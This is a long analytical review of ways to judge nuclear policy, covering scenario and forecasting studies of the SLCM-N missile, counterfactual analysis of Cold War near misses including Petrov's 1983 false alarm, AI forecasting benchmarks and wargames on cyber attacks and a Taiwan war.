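For the workshop, participants listed political, technological and military factors and ranked them by how uncertain they were and how much they would affect the missile's value. They ended with two axes. One was the pace of technological change, especially in finding and striking targets. The other was whether allies and adversaries see US nuclear forces as defensive or offensive. Both bear directly on the weapon, unlike Scoblic's axes for 2043. Separate teams then judged the missile in one future each:

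| Future | Technological change | How others see US forces | Judged effect of the missile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Managed Deterrence | Steady | Defensive | Marginal: mostly duplicates other weapons, useful in a few regional cases |
| Assertive Stability | Steady | Offensive | Stabilising in peacetime and early in a crisis, destabilising in war |
| Adaptive Deterrence | Disruptive | Defensive | Stabilising throughout, according to the team; only under narrow conditions, according to the researchers |
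| Technological Coercion | Disruptive | Offensive | Mostly destabilising |

In Managed Deterrence, allies already feel safe and adversaries are not especially afraid, so an extra option changes little. The team also thought that leaders pay more attention to whether a weapon is nuclear than to fine differences among nuclear weapons.

The missile matters most in Assertive Stability. Before a war, it shows Asian allies that the United States intends to stay and makes China more careful about coercing them. During a war, the team expected Chinese leaders to fear that Washington would use it against their command system, which might lead them to escalate earlier. A government preparing for this future would have to weigh the prewar benefit against this risk of escalation. Large or conspicuous deployments also alarmed adversaries more, so the number of missiles would matter as well as the decision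 to build them.

In Technological Coercion, adversaries see nearly every new American weapon as preparation for early use. They disperse their forces and consider launching on warning of an attack. Some allies welcome the missile as overdue, and others fear it could drag them into a nuclear war.

### Fifteen questions about 2035

The researchers next asked experts for probabilities on 15 questions, nearly all about events by the end of 2035. The published list has only 14 different questions because it repeats the one on whether South Korea or Japan will obtain a nuclear weapon. Others are about whether China will try to seize Taiwan or abandon its pledge never to use nuclear weapons first, whether the United States will leave NATO or test a nuclear weapon, and when the missile will enter service.

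Nelson and Kvaratskhelia gave each question a weight for each future, based on two criteria. "Necessity" is whether the future could exist without the development. "Constraint power" is how far the development would limit leaders' choices, for example by reducing warning time. The weight was the higher of the two scores. They looked at whether the heavily weighted developments for each future were likely or unlikely, rather than multiplying the weights by the probabilities and adding up the results.

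The experts agreed most strongly that China's arsenal would grow. They also thought it relatively likely that submarine detection would improve and that confidence in missile defence would grow. They saw a meaningful chance that China would attack Taiwan, that Russia would rewrite its doctrine in response to American sea-based weapons, and that the United States would resume nuclear testing. They thought it fairly unlikely that China would threaten nuclear use over Taiwan or drop its no-first-use pledge, that the United States would leave NATO or the Non-Proliferation Treaty, or that South Korea or Japan would build a bomb.

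The researchers inferred from this pattern that technology would be disruptive while alliances and treaties mostly held, a future they call Adaptive Deterrence. They ranked it the most likely, with Assertive Stability a fragile second. They found Managed Deterrence increasingly implausible because it requires technology to stay steady. Technological Coercion requires nuclear threats or broken alliances, which the experts did not expect.

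### Problems with the ranking

There is little evidence for disruptive technology, and China can add warheads without it. The estimate published with the Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *Chinese nuclear weapons, 2026* (2026) is about 620 Chinese warheads in July 2026. The forecasting question is whether China will have more than 1,000 strategic warheads by the end of 2035. That would take about 40 more a year, mostly on types of missile that China already has, or about 50 a year if the count excludes the roughly 100 warheads that the Bulletin assigns to missiles of less than intercontinental range.

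The forecasts on submarines and missile defence concern technology, but they would be settled by a survey. In 2035 the researchers would ask the same experts whether adversaries can reliably track US submarines and whether US defences can stop a limited strike. The answer to each question is yes if at least half of those who reply agree, so the experts are predicting their own future opinions. This is reasonable in that governments keep such facts secret and deterrence depends on beliefs. But the beliefs that matter are those of leaders in Beijing, Moscow and Washington, and American specialists may not share them. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia also report that experts disagree about whether such technologies will transform the military balance, which is hard to reconcile with ranking a disruptive future first.

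The other axis is how other countries perceive US forces, and most of the questions do not measure it. Chinese leaders could regard American forces as offensive, build more missiles in response and still keep their no-first-use pledge. The question closest to this axis is whether Russia will cite American sea-based weapons as a reason to change its posture. The experts gave that a meaningful probability, which counts against a future in which other countries see US forces as defensive.

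Nelson and Kvaratskhelia's two most likely futures lie diagonally across the matrix, and from this they concluded that American posture follows the pace of technology. They argue that when technology changes quickly, leaders become unsure how others will interpret their actions and turn cautious. This is plausible, but none of the questions tested it. A test would have required experts to estimate the chance of a defensive posture if technology is disruptive, and again if it is steady. The explanation is also about what American leaders choose, although the posture axis describes what other governments perceive.

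No expert gave a probability for any of the four futures as a whole, so the researchers inferred the ranking. The participants who worked on Assertive Stability thought it was the most plausible future. They may have been right, or spending hours on one story may have made it easier to believe, as the unpacking effect would predict.

The team assigned to Adaptive Deterrence raises a more serious difficulty. It quickly decided that the missile would be stabilising in peacetime, crisis and war, and did not explore how adversaries might misread it. It even suggested adding versions for surface ships and road vehicles. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia openly supplied a second reading of this future themselves, in which the same deployments frighten adversaries who have little time to decide. Their reading is at least as plausible as the team's, but one of their main findings, that the most likely future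 is not the one in which the missile is most useful, depends on it. On the team's reading, the missile is a pillar of deterrence in the most likely future, as the missile's supporters say.

New START, the last treaty limiting US and Russian strategic forces, expired in February 2026, the month the study appeared. Albertson, Amato and colleagues write for the Atlantic Council that its end raises urgent questions about how large US forces should be. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia acknowledge that the experts made their forecasts before the treaty ended and before the tensions over Greenland. Adaptive Deterrence assumes that formal restraints largely persist, so the experts might now give it less support.

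The most surprising result, given in an endnote, is that the experts came to treat limited nuclear use by 2035 as more likely than not while listing the factors that might matter. A 50 percent chance over ten years is about 6.7 percent a year, almost twice the highest constant rate consistent with the record since 1945. The experts formed this impression in discussion, and they may have thought that the danger had risen. Still, nuclear use would change how everyone judges a low-yield missile, and none of the 15 questions is directly about whether it will happen.

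The study had no control group, so it can't show that the scenarios changed anyone's thinking. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia expected the scenarios to make participants less attached to present-day assumptions. The Adaptive Deterrence team's quick verdict suggests this does not always happen.

### What policymakers could take from it

The study is more useful on how to deploy the missile than on whether to build it. Nelson and Kvaratskhelia recommend treating it as a hedge and tying its numbers and visibility to signposts such as more explicit Chinese nuclear signalling or Russian planning that refers to US sea-based weapons. The Navy has not settled many of these choices, or has kept them secret, so the advice could still influence them. But the advice is not yet precise enough to follow, because Nelson and Kvaratskhelia do not say how explicit China's signalling would have to become, or whether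 the United States should respond by deploying more missiles or fewer. The study's futures could support either response, because a more assertive China could make allies want the missile and also make it more dangerous in a crisis.

The researchers also did not ask whether the missile would make nuclear war more or less likely, which is what the two sides most disagree about. Their one question about cancelling it was whether Chinese officials would publicly say that the decision had affected their thinking on Taiwan. Open Nuclear Network's *US-China Nuclear Escalation Risk* shows how to ask forecasters about the risk of war. Its experts estimated a 1.3 percent chance of a US-China nuclear exchange by 2030, rising to 3.4 percent if the United States deployed nuclear weapons in the region and falling to 1.1 percent if it did not. Together, these estimates imply about a 9 percent chance of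 such a deployment.

A supporter of SLCM-N could object that these figures mix the effect of the weapons with the effect of the bad relations that would prompt Washington to send them. The first SLCM-Ns are also not due until 2032. But each side could estimate how much of the increase the weapons cause, and the two could argue about their estimates.

The public debate has changed little. In March 2026, Trachtenberg (2026) used the Confidence group's argument about proportionate replies in *Full Steam Ahead on the SLCM-N* to defend putting the missile on surface ships too. Critics such as Maurer (2025), in *Don't Make a Submarine-Launched Cruise Missile a Priority*, had already argued that it should not be a priority. In November, UA.News' *US Navy signs Raytheon deal to develop nuclear missile* reported two further comments. Tong Zhao of the Carnegie Endowment noted that submarines could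 deploy the missile covertly, and the Japanese scholar Misato Matsuoka warned that an adversary might mistake a conventional launch for a nuclear one.

Japan is considering an emergency exception to its ban on port visits by US ships carrying nuclear weapons. Its decision would be better evidence of what one ally wants than the opinions of American experts, though Japan may have many reasons besides this missile.

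The timetable limits how much policymakers can learn before they commit. Most of the study's questions run to the end of 2035, more than three years after Congress wants the first missiles available. For the question about when SLCM-N will enter service, either a declaration of readiness or a first operational deployment counts. If the Navy sends a few missiles to sea by September 2032, as envisaged in the law, the answer will be "sooner than 2034". Nelson and Kvaratskhelia, though, set their scenarios in the mid-2030s because they did not expect the missile before then.

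## Historical counterfactuals and near misses

Officials who must choose weapons before they know whether the forecasts about them are right also look to the past for lessons, but analysts can attribute the absence of nuclear war since 1945 to either deterrence or luck. The first explanation implies that a major war would have broken out without deterrence, and the second that some incident could easily have ended in a nuclear explosion. Both claims are counterfactuals. In a counterfactual, the changed condition is called the antecedent and what follows from it is called the consequent.

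The case that luck helped prevent nuclear war rests mostly on near misses, incidents that could have led to nuclear use but did not. Whether an incident could have done so is a counterfactual question, so two historians may agree on nearly every fact about it and still disagree about whether it was a near miss.

### Cuba in 1962 and the false alarm of 1983

On 27 October 1962, near the end of the Cuban missile crisis, Soviet officers in Cuba shot down an American U-2 spy plane without permission from Moscow. The same day, another U-2 went off course near the North Pole and flew over Soviet territory. Soviet fighters took off to intercept it, and the US Air Force sent up fighters with nuclear-armed missiles to protect it.

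The same day, American destroyers dropped practice depth charges near a Soviet submarine, B-59, to make it surface. They did not know it carried a nuclear torpedo. The submarine was out of contact with Moscow, and its crew was suffering from heat and exhaustion. According to one crew member, the captain, Valentin Savitsky, thought war might have begun and ordered his men to ready the torpedo. Vasily Arkhipov, a senior officer who happened to be travelling on B-59, then persuaded him to surface. Other veterans of the mission have doubted that Savitsky gave the order.

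The other famous case is a Soviet false alarm on 26 September 1983, a few weeks after a Soviet fighter shot down a Korean airliner. Lieutenant Colonel Stanislav Petrov was on duty at the command centre for a new satellite warning system when it reported one American missile launch and then four more. The computer gave the warning its highest reliability rating. Petrov told his superiors that it was a false alarm because he thought the United States would hardly start a war with five missiles, he distrusted the new system, and the ground radars had detected nothing. Investigators later concluded that the satellites had mistaken sunlight reflecting off high clouds for missile exhaust.

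### Luck or safeguards

Benoît Pelopidas, a French political scientist, argued in 2017 that scholars and officials are too confident that governments can manage nuclear crises. He calls an outcome lucky if nuclear weapons stayed unused for reasons unrelated to the controls on them, or because those controls failed. Richard Ned Lebow, an American political scientist who has written with Pelopidas on the Cuban missile crisis, also thinks the leaders' wish to avoid war was not enough to explain its peaceful ending. Katzenstein similarly credits submarine captains and base commanders with stopping escalation that neither Kennedy nor Khrushchev controlled.

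Bruno Tertrais, a French strategist, reviewed the known incidents in the same year and concluded that prudence and good safeguards are enough to explain the record without luck. American false alarms partly support his view. In November 1979, a training exercise on a warning computer looked like a full Soviet attack. Officers checked the satellites and radars directly, found no missiles, and ended the alert within minutes.

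Thomas Schelling was even more confident at the time. Katzenstein recounts that the film director Stanley Kubrick visited Schelling shortly after the Cuban crisis, looking for a believable way for a nuclear war to start, and that Schelling could not think of one. Schelling's theory allowed for accidents, which he treated as a danger that one side could use to frighten the other. He thought leaders would become more careful as they saw the danger grow.

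Petrov's decision can be read as evidence of a working safeguard or of luck. The Soviet military put an officer between the satellites and the General Staff, and he exercised judgment, so one could say that the safeguard worked. But Petrov later said that he was the only officer on his team with a civilian education, and that his colleagues, who had learned to obey orders, would have raised the alarm. If he was right, the outcome depended on who was on duty. The safeguard deserves the credit if most officers on the roster would have made the same decision. For B-59, a similar question is what Savitsky would have done if Arkhipov had been on one of the other submarines.

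A mistake by Petrov might not have led to war. Pavel Podvig, a specialist on Russian nuclear forces, argues that Soviet commanders would have waited for ground radars to confirm an attack before launching, and the radars would have found nothing.

Counting near misses does not settle the dispute, because the risk also depends on how close each incident came to nuclear use, which is a counterfactual question. Suppose there have been ten since 1945. If each had a 1 percent chance of ending in nuclear use, the chance of avoiding it in all ten was about 90 percent. If each had a 10 percent chance, it was about 35 percent. Someone who found the 1 and 10 percent figures equally credible beforehand should now consider the 1 percent figure about 72 percent likely, so a long list of incidents that all ended safely is mild evidence that the safeguards work. The list is still a reason for concern, because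 ten incidents in eighty years would mean a yearly risk of about 0.13 percent at the lower figure and 1.3 percent at the higher one.

### Carr's objection

Many historians distrust counterfactuals. The best-known critic, E. H. Carr, called them parlour games. As Levy (2015) summarises his complaint in *Counterfactuals, Causal Inference, and Historical Analysis*, writers of counterfactual history pick turning points arbitrarily, speculate about what came next, and choose stories that suit their opinions. The same can happen with near misses. A supporter of disarmament may pick the B-59 incident, assume that one torpedo would have led to a general war, and conclude that nuclear weapons are too dangerous to keep. Similarly, a supporter of deterrence may assume that a third world war would have happened without the bomb.

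The main reply is that historians cannot explain anything without counterfactuals. Saying that Arkhipov prevented a nuclear explosion implies that there would, or at least might, have been one without him. Carr himself described history as a study of causes. Levy adds that leaders choose by comparing possible futures, so to understand why Kennedy preferred a blockade to an air strike, a historian has to reconstruct what Kennedy thought an air strike would lead to. *What Went Wrong* (2020), an essay on US-Chinese relations, quotes the historian Ernest May on the fall of France in 1940. May preferred to state his counterfactuals openly.

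These replies show that counterfactuals are unavoidable, but not that any particular one is believable. Carr was right that a writer who follows no rules can reach any conclusion.

### Testing a counterfactual about 1983

Philip Tetlock and the political scientist Aaron Belkin proposed rules for good counterfactuals in their 1996 book *Counterfactual Thought Experiments in World Politics*. A counterfactual should state its antecedent and consequent clearly, connect them logically, change as little of history as possible, fit established theory and statistics, and have testable implications. Governments are now considering AI for early warning, so a natural counterfactual to examine is what would have happened in 1983 if an AI system had rated the reliability of the warning Petrov received.

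A counterfactual needs a clear antecedent and consequent. "If the Soviet Union had had AI, there would have been a nuclear war" fails because it does not say what the AI did or how the war began. A better version is "If software had estimated the probability that the satellite warning was real and shown it to the duty officer, Petrov would have reported a real attack." The consequent is now a single report on one night. Getting from that report to nuclear war would take several more steps, each requiring its own argument.

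**Logical consistency.** The claim assumes that Petrov would have believed the software. But the real computer had already given the warning its highest rating, and he had ignored it, so the argument needs a reason why a second rating would have persuaded him. Perhaps the software had a long record of being right. Petrov might also not have been on duty, since an army that trusted its software might have seen less need for an engineer who understood the system's weaknesses and replaced him with a soldier trained to follow it. Johnson, who adapts these tests in *Counterfactual thinking & nuclear risk in the digital age*, cites the political scientist Robert Jervis's point that changing one thing in world politics usually changes others, so "all else being equal" is seldom a safe assumption.

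Levy distinguishes "plausible world" counterfactuals, which need only a small and easily imagined change, from "miracle" counterfactuals, which need not explain how the change could have come about. Putting today's AI in a Soviet bunker in 1983 is a miracle counterfactual. A Soviet Union with such computers would probably also have had better satellites, which might not have been fooled by clouds. The smallest workable change is to add a few rules to the existing computer, such as lowering a warning's rating when the sun is at a certain angle or when only a handful of missiles appear. Soviet programmers could have written those rules at the time if they had thought of them. But this version is less informative about the AI that governments are considering now, whose behaviour developers do not write out rule by rule.

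Psychologists have found that people often accept a machine's advice too readily, a tendency known as automation bias, but may stop trusting a machine after seeing it make a mistake. The first finding suggests that an officer would have followed the software, and the second that an officer who had seen earlier glitches would have dismissed it. Which finding applied depends on how often the officers had seen the software make mistakes, and a counterfactual that does not specify this can predict either result.

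Suppose the chance of an American attack on any given night was 1 in 100,000, or about 0.4 percent a year. Suppose also that a real attack would certainly trigger the alarm, and that the satellites gave a false alarm on one night in 1,000. Then only about 1 percent of alarms would be real. If the designers had assumed one false alarm in 10 million nights, the same calculation would have put the probability that Petrov's alarm was real at 99 percent. The system was new, so nobody knew its true rate of false alarms, and the software's answer would have depended mainly on its designers' guess at that rate.

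If officers tend to follow a reliability rating, they should also do so in exercises. Researchers could show duty officers a simulated false alarm, with a high reliability rating for some and a low one for others, and compare their reports. Records of Soviet drills might also show how often Petrov's colleagues overruled the computer. Both kinds of evidence would be relevant to today's systems as well as to the 1983 false alarm.

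Levy adds that analysts should consider whether the people involved would have acted to bring events back to their original course, and should test a counterfactual against its rivals. On Podvig's account, even if Petrov had reported an attack, commanders would have brought events back on course by waiting for radar. The rival counterfactual is that better software would have made the night safer. A program that took the angle of the sun into account would have given the warning a low rating, and an officer less sceptical than Petrov would then also have recognised the false alarm.

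The tests therefore do not settle the direction of the effect, but they show that it depends mainly on the assumed rate of false alarms, the officers' past experience with the software and the time available for a second check. A government could ask about all three before buying a warning system.

### Counterfactuals about the future

Steven Weber, a political scientist who contributed a chapter to Tetlock and Belkin's book, thought counterfactual reasoning could also be applied to the future. As Johnson explains it, a writer of counterfactual history chooses a moment, changes something, and works out what would have followed. From that moment on, the story is an imagined future, even if its dates lie in the past. Weber's "counterfactual history of the future" starts from the present or later. It aims to challenge what Johnson calls the "official future", the assumptions about what lies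 ahead that officials have stopped questioning.

Stories about the future are open to the objection that a writer can invent anything, whereas known events limit stories about the past. Johnson responded by relying on tested generalisations, staying within current science, and using mostly technologies that already exist or soon will. He wrote three stories in which such technologies turn a crisis between the United States and China into a nuclear one. He gave no probabilities and described the stories as illustrations.

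In the second story, a conflict has just begun in the South China Sea. A terrorist group, a criminal gang or some state's proxy carries out a false-flag cyberattack, disguised as someone else's, on US and Chinese early-warning satellites. Nobody can trace it. Both governments deny responsibility, and each believes the other is preparing a first strike.

The United States fears losing its warning of an attack and raises its nuclear alert. To show resolve and, it hopes, calm the crisis, it also plants malicious software in China's conventional command network. The software accidentally disables part of the nuclear network. Chinese leaders think Washington is trying to cut them off from their nuclear forces, so they delegate launch authority in advance to AI decision-support systems. Then, under pressure at home and still without evidence of who attacked the satellites, China fires a limited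 nuclear strike at American bases on Guam. The United States regards this as unprovoked aggression. Strategists use the term "catalytic war" for a nuclear war between two parties that a third party sets off.

Some parts of the story are credible. In 2017, American soldiers and their families in South Korea received fake evacuation orders, and Johnson suggests that a similar trick during a crisis might look like preparation for war. But the military quickly exposed the fake, which is evidence against the story.

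Other steps are weaker. Johnson doesn't adequately explain why Washington would try to calm a crisis by attacking China's command network. The role of AI is also unclear. Decision-support software usually means software that suggests options to a human who decides, so a system with launch authority wouldn't qualify. Johnson's account of the strike on Guam refers to domestic pressure and missing evidence, which affect leaders more than software. The story could have ended the same way if China had delegated authority to generals instead, so the AI may not be necessary to the plot, as the cyberattacks are.

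Johnson's hypothesis is that nuclear rivals with emerging technologies are more likely to use force in ways that could escalate to nuclear war. He concludes that each story supports it, because the escalation would have been much less likely without the technologies. But he wrote the stories to show technology causing escalation, so their endings cannot be evidence that it would do so in reality.

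Johnson's story also breaks a rule he adopts from the political scientist James Fearon, which is to use counterfactuals only over short spans in which few causes interact. Johnson finds that the causes in his stories were "demonstrably interdependent and mutually reinforcing".

A "future counterfactual" seems hard to distinguish from a carefully written scenario. In the usual definition, which Levy quotes, a counterfactual starts from a condition known or supposed to be false, but nobody knows whether a false-flag attack on warning satellites will happen. Johnson himself calls the term an oxymoron. Scenario writers could still usefully adopt Tetlock and Belkin's tests without calling their scenarios counterfactuals, because most scenario methods do not require them to defend each link between cause and outcome.

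Johnson could have written each story twice, once with the technology and once without it, and asked specialists who did not know his hypothesis to judge each step in both versions. The comparison would at least have shown which steps the specialists thought the technology made more likely. It would have resembled the conditional questions that Williams and colleagues put to forecasters, with a worked-out chain of causes behind each answer.

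### Experiments on the Cuban crisis

In 2001, Tetlock and Lebow tested how counterfactuals affect specialists' views of the Cuban missile crisis. For each day of the crisis, participants judged in hindsight how likely a peaceful ending had been and how likely a more violent one had been. The two probabilities should add up to one. Some participants first divided the violent endings according to features such as whether the fighting spread beyond the Caribbean or whether anyone used nuclear weapons.

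Participants who considered the violent endings in detail judged them more probable and the peaceful outcome less inevitable. Levy cites such work as evidence that counterfactuals reduce hindsight bias, the tendency to think after an event that it was bound to happen. But the participants' probabilities now added up to more than one, the same unpacking effect that vivid scenarios produce, so at least some of the change was an error. Nobody knows the true chance of war in October 1962, so the experiments cannot show whether the participants' estimates became more accurate.

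Specialists who trusted nuclear deterrence tended to reject the idea that the crisis had nearly ended in war, especially if they preferred simple explanations. Judgments about near misses may therefore depend more on the theories people already hold than on the incidents.

### Scoring counterfactuals

After a failure, US intelligence analysts draw lessons from counterfactual judgements about what would have prevented it. IARPA, the intelligence agencies' research funding body, noted in *Forecasting Counterfactuals in Uncontrolled Settings (FOCUS)* that researchers had hardly ever measured whether such lessons were correct. Its FOCUS programme tried to do so using simulations, which organisers can rerun with one thing changed to check people's predictions. Hundreds of people took part. The competing teams included one led by Tetlock and the psychologist Barbara Mellers, according to Luckbox's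 *The Superforecasters*.

IARPA states that the programme improved analysts' ability to learn from the past, but its summary gives no scores. Scoblic, Karvetski and Tetlock (2021), in *Did Sino-American Relations Have to Deteriorate?*, write that research in simulated worlds has reinforced the finding that top forecasters can give well-calibrated probabilities. They also give no figures, and Tetlock's own team had competed in that field. The programme showed that organisers can score counterfactual forecasts, but these summaries do not establish how accurate the forecasts were or which methods improved them most.

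More recent work with AI models does include scores. *ForecastBench-Sim* (Lee, Merrill and Karger, 2026) uses Freeciv, a strategy game in which civilisations compete over many turns. Forecasters receive a report on the game at turn 60 and predict what will happen later. For counterfactual questions, the researchers make one change to the saved game, such as giving one civilisation a new form of government. Nine AI models each forecast better on average when told about the change, but the gains were small, between 0.013 and 0.062. In a check on one model, Opus 4.5, adding a meaningless condition left the Brier score at about 0.17, while the real change of government raised it to 0.36. Lee and colleagues take this as a sign that the model was responding to more than the wording. But 0.36 is worse than a constant 50 percent forecast would score, so the model's forecasts on those questions were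 inaccurate.

Forecasts without any intervention also got worse the further ahead they looked, with the nine models' average Brier score rising from 0.205 at 30 turns to 0.264 at 210. In a small pilot, ten people predicted quantities such as the number of cities, and their combined forecasts did little better than spreading the probability evenly over the possible answers. The models included GPT-5.1 and others from 2025, so newer ones may do better. But the computer-controlled civilisations follow fixed rules, and Lee and colleagues warn that skill at predicting them may not carry over to opponents who adapt as people do.

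Another proposal is to replay a game from the same starting position many times with different random events. If a civilisation goes to war in 30 of 100 replays, a forecaster who gave a 30 percent chance of war was right, whatever happened in any single game. Historians can't replay the Cuban missile crisis this way, so they can't say how close it came to nuclear war.

### Checking judgments about real history

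For real events, Scoblic and colleagues settled for measuring how much a counterfactual would change someone's beliefs. They drew on 15 interviews and many published works to sort American opinion on China into four schools, and estimated the probabilities that each school would give to five possible futures. They then worked out how four changes to history would alter those probabilities. For example, if Washington had pressed Taiwan harder to prepare its defences, the most worried school's estimate of the chance that China lashes out militarily within ten years would have fallen only from 39 to 32 percent. Some famous turning points seemed to have little effect on what people now expect. The weakness is that the researchers estimated the schools' probabilities themselves.

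The same approach could narrow the argument about near misses. Researchers could ask Pelopidas and Tertrais how much their estimates of future nuclear danger would change if new evidence proved that Savitsky had given the order to ready the torpedo, or that he had not. If neither changed his estimate much, their dispute would be about something other than B-59, such as how far to trust military organisations in general.

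Gill, Trachtenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Predicting the Past*, suggest that historians write "retrodictions", which are predictions of what unseen documents will show, and state their confidence in them before archives release the documents. In a tournament, organisers who have already read newly released papers would ask other historians to predict what is in them. Retrodictions could test claims that bear on what would have happened if Petrov had reported an attack, such as whether Soviet orders required commanders to wait for radar confirmation, but they cannot settle the counterfactual itself. Scholars would have to choose questions that documents are likely to answer, and Russian military archives may stay closed. A related research project plans to test up to 300 retrodictions, with nuclear proliferation as one of its three subjects.

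## Wargames with human players

Wargame organisers can invent a crisis and run it as often as they can find players, whereas historians cannot rerun a real one. Schelling ran such games at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) in the 1950s and 1960s. Probably the best argument for wargames is his remark that nobody can list the things that would never occur to him. A scenario writer invents the moves of both sides, so he is limited to what he can think of, but an opposing team can do something he would never have considered.

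### How a nuclear wargame runs

Organisers write a scenario, divide the players into teams and give them roles, such as president or theatre commander. In each turn the teams discuss the situation and decide what to do. A control team works out the results, by fixed rules or its own judgment, and describes the new situation. Afterwards the players explain why they acted as they did. Panda and Reddie (2026), in *I'm Sorry, Dave. I'm Afraid I Can't De-escalate*, consider this discussion essential because players' reasoning can be as informative as their choices, especially when organisers run a game only once or twice.

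Some games are for teaching, such as RAND's *A Strange Game*, designed by Worman, Frelinger and colleagues (2023), which introduces players to the theory of using nuclear weapons. Exploratory games examine a new problem, usually in one or two sessions. In an experimental game, organisers run the same scenario many times, changing one condition, and compare what the players do.

An exploratory game can also begin with a nuclear explosion. In RAND's "The Day After..." exercises for the US Air Force, which Millot, Molander and Wilson (1993) summarise, teams had to respond to scenarios in which someone had used nuclear weapons against the United States, an ally or another country. Participants then returned to the present to consider what a government might do to prevent the crisis. Scoblic's workshop on 2043 had no such stage. Because RAND's organisers wrote the nuclear attack into the scenarios,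 the exercises could not show whether a leader would order one.

### Cold War officials at play

In *Would U.S. Leaders Push the Button?* (2018), the political scientist Reid Pauly studied the declassified records of 26 American wargames from 1958 to 1972 for evidence of whether leaders would use nuclear weapons. The players included senior officials, some of whom, such as the national security adviser McGeorge Bundy, also dealt with real nuclear crises. Pauly found the players reluctant to use nuclear weapons and counted the reasons they gave.

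Ludvik (2019), in *Article Review 120*, counts the reasons players gave against using nuclear weapons. Players mentioned the fear of retaliation in twelve games, the lack of any military need for nuclear weapons in nine, and damage to their country's reputation in eight. They raised ethical objections in three games and the danger of setting a precedent in one. Fear of retaliation was the only reason given in five games. The organisers of a game called DETEX tried to make small nuclear weapons as attractive and safe to use as possible, but the players still did not see how using them would deter further attacks.

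Ludvik finds about a quarter of Pauly's classifications debatable, and he objects that the article gives too little detail about the scenarios. It identifies one scenario only as a "Poland crisis". If that scenario resembled the Soviet invasion of Hungary in 1956, when NATO did not intervene, no one would have expected the players to use nuclear weapons.

Ludvik concludes that few policymakers felt a moral taboo against nuclear weapons. The counts don't support so strong a conclusion, because people can act on a moral judgment without stating it. *Moral Choices Without Moral Language* (2021), a study of RAND's games in the 1950s, treats face-to-face play as essential to understanding the players' ethics. The records Pauly used are better evidence of which arguments officials thought would persuade their colleagues than of what the officials themselves felt.

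Officials were also much more cautious than Stanford undergraduates who played similar games in the 1960s. Researchers who recruit students or members of the public may therefore overestimate how readily a government would use nuclear weapons.

### Confidence in a cyber weapon

In *Hacking Nuclear Stability*, Schneider, Schechter and Shaffer (2023) ran one game with 115 teams and 580 players in eleven locations, including the Naval War College, Thailand and Argentina. About 71 percent of the players were American, and 16 percent had nuclear expertise. Teams of four to six acted as the cabinet of a nuclear-armed country with an equally strong neighbour. In the first scenario, the neighbour seizes a disputed border region. In the second, it invades and considers using nuclear weapons first.

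The researchers randomly varied two conditions. Some teams learned that they could probably disable the enemy's nuclear command system (NC3) with a cyberattack. Some learned that the enemy could probably do the same to them. The table gives the percentage of teams in each group that chose each action:

| Team's situation | Nuclear alert, first scenario | Nuclear use, first scenario | Nuclear use, second scenario |
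|---|---|---|---|
| Can disable enemy NC3 | 41 | 0 | 21 |
| Can disable enemy NC3 and is vulnerable | 38 | 0 | 11 |
| Is vulnerable | 28 | 0 | 0 |
| Neither | 28 | 0 | 0 |

The vulnerable teams in this game were more often restrained, partly because they doubted that their own weapons would work. Many theorists had expected vulnerable countries to strike first, before they lost control of their weapons. The teams that could attack the enemy's NC3 took greater risks. In the second scenario, 43 teams planned attacks on the enemy's nuclear forces, and 39 of those teams included a cyberattack on its NC3.

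Few teams used nuclear weapons, so the percentages are based on small numbers. If the four groups were about equal in size, 21 and 11 percent represent roughly six teams and three. If the cyber weapon had made no difference, the chance that all nine teams had it would be about 1 in 500, but the difference between six and three could easily be due to chance.

Schneider and colleagues attribute the risk-taking to overconfidence. This is hard to establish for most teams, because their briefing said that the cyberattack had "a high probability of success". The researchers deliberately made it more powerful than a real one would probably be. The teams without the weapon provide better evidence. Over 30 percent of them planned to attack the enemy's NC3 in the second scenario, although their handouts stated that they had no access to it. They either assumed that a capable state could always find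 a way in or had not read the handout carefully.

Many vulnerable teams tried to protect their ability to retaliate by automating nuclear launches or letting lower-ranking commanders order them. One team told its commanders to retaliate after a nuclear attack or a successful attack on its nuclear command, control and communications (NC3), so a hacker could have started a nuclear war without anyone having fired a missile.

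Teams had no opponent and got no response to their plans, and the second scenario was the same whatever they had done in the first. This made the 115 teams easy to compare, but none had to cope with a failed cyberattack or an enemy's reaction. The results are therefore much better evidence of what groups plan to do in a crisis than of how the crisis would develop.

Experiments that give players AI decision-support software would be a natural next step, but few results have been published. The European Leadership Network's *Play to Prevent* recommends that governments and donors fund games that test how people and machines work together under pressure. The recent example it gives, an exercise on the risks of adding AI to nuclear command by the Institute for Security and Technology, a US think tank, was not an experiment. Games played entirely by AI models cannot fill the gap because, as Panda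 and Reddie argue, they produce data about the models, not about people.

Researchers could adapt the design of Schneider and colleagues by giving some teams recommendations from software, others the same recommendations from human advisers, and the rest none. Some recommendations would have to be wrong, so that the researchers could see whether players noticed.

### Fifteen wars over Taiwan

*Confronting Armageddon* (Cancian, Cancian and Heginbotham, 2024) reports on 15 wargames about a Chinese invasion of Taiwan in 2028, run by the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, and MIT. The 85 experts who took part played American, Japanese and Chinese theatre commanders in opposing teams. About a third of them were senior officers, former senior officials or senior scholars with government experience. Each turn covered three and a half days of war, and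 probability tables determined the outcomes of battles. After every turn, the teams could offer each other a ceasefire.

Commanders could recommend nuclear strikes but not order them. The control team played the national leaders and, unknown to the players, approved every request, because the researchers wanted to observe as much nuclear use as possible. The researchers also varied whether American forces could attack mainland China with conventional weapons and whether China had low-yield nuclear weapons.

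Five games ended with Chinese troops withdrawing from Taiwan under a ceasefire, and five with China keeping an enclave on the island. One ended with China's forces there destroyed, and one without a settlement. The other three ended in general nuclear war.

The invasion ran into serious trouble in 12 games, and in seven of those the Chinese team used nuclear weapons to avoid defeat. Two American teams responded by withdrawing. One attacked China's nuclear forces, but enough Chinese missiles survived to force a settlement that left China with an enclave. Three attacked Chinese cities or targets inside them, and all three games ended in general nuclear war. The last team fired eight warheads at Chinese troops on Taiwan, and both sides then agreed to return to the prewar situation.

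Cancian and colleagues call this last response the best nuclear option and recommend that the United States prepare for it. They have only one example, though, and a response that works one time in three could well succeed in a single trial.

One American team used nuclear weapons first because it wrongly thought it was losing. By the end of the first week, the United States and Japan had typically lost 270 aircraft and 20 ships, including two aircraft carriers. The control team thought the Americans would recover, but the losses shocked another team into accepting a bad settlement. This supports the modest recommendation to use wargames to prepare leaders for heavy early losses.

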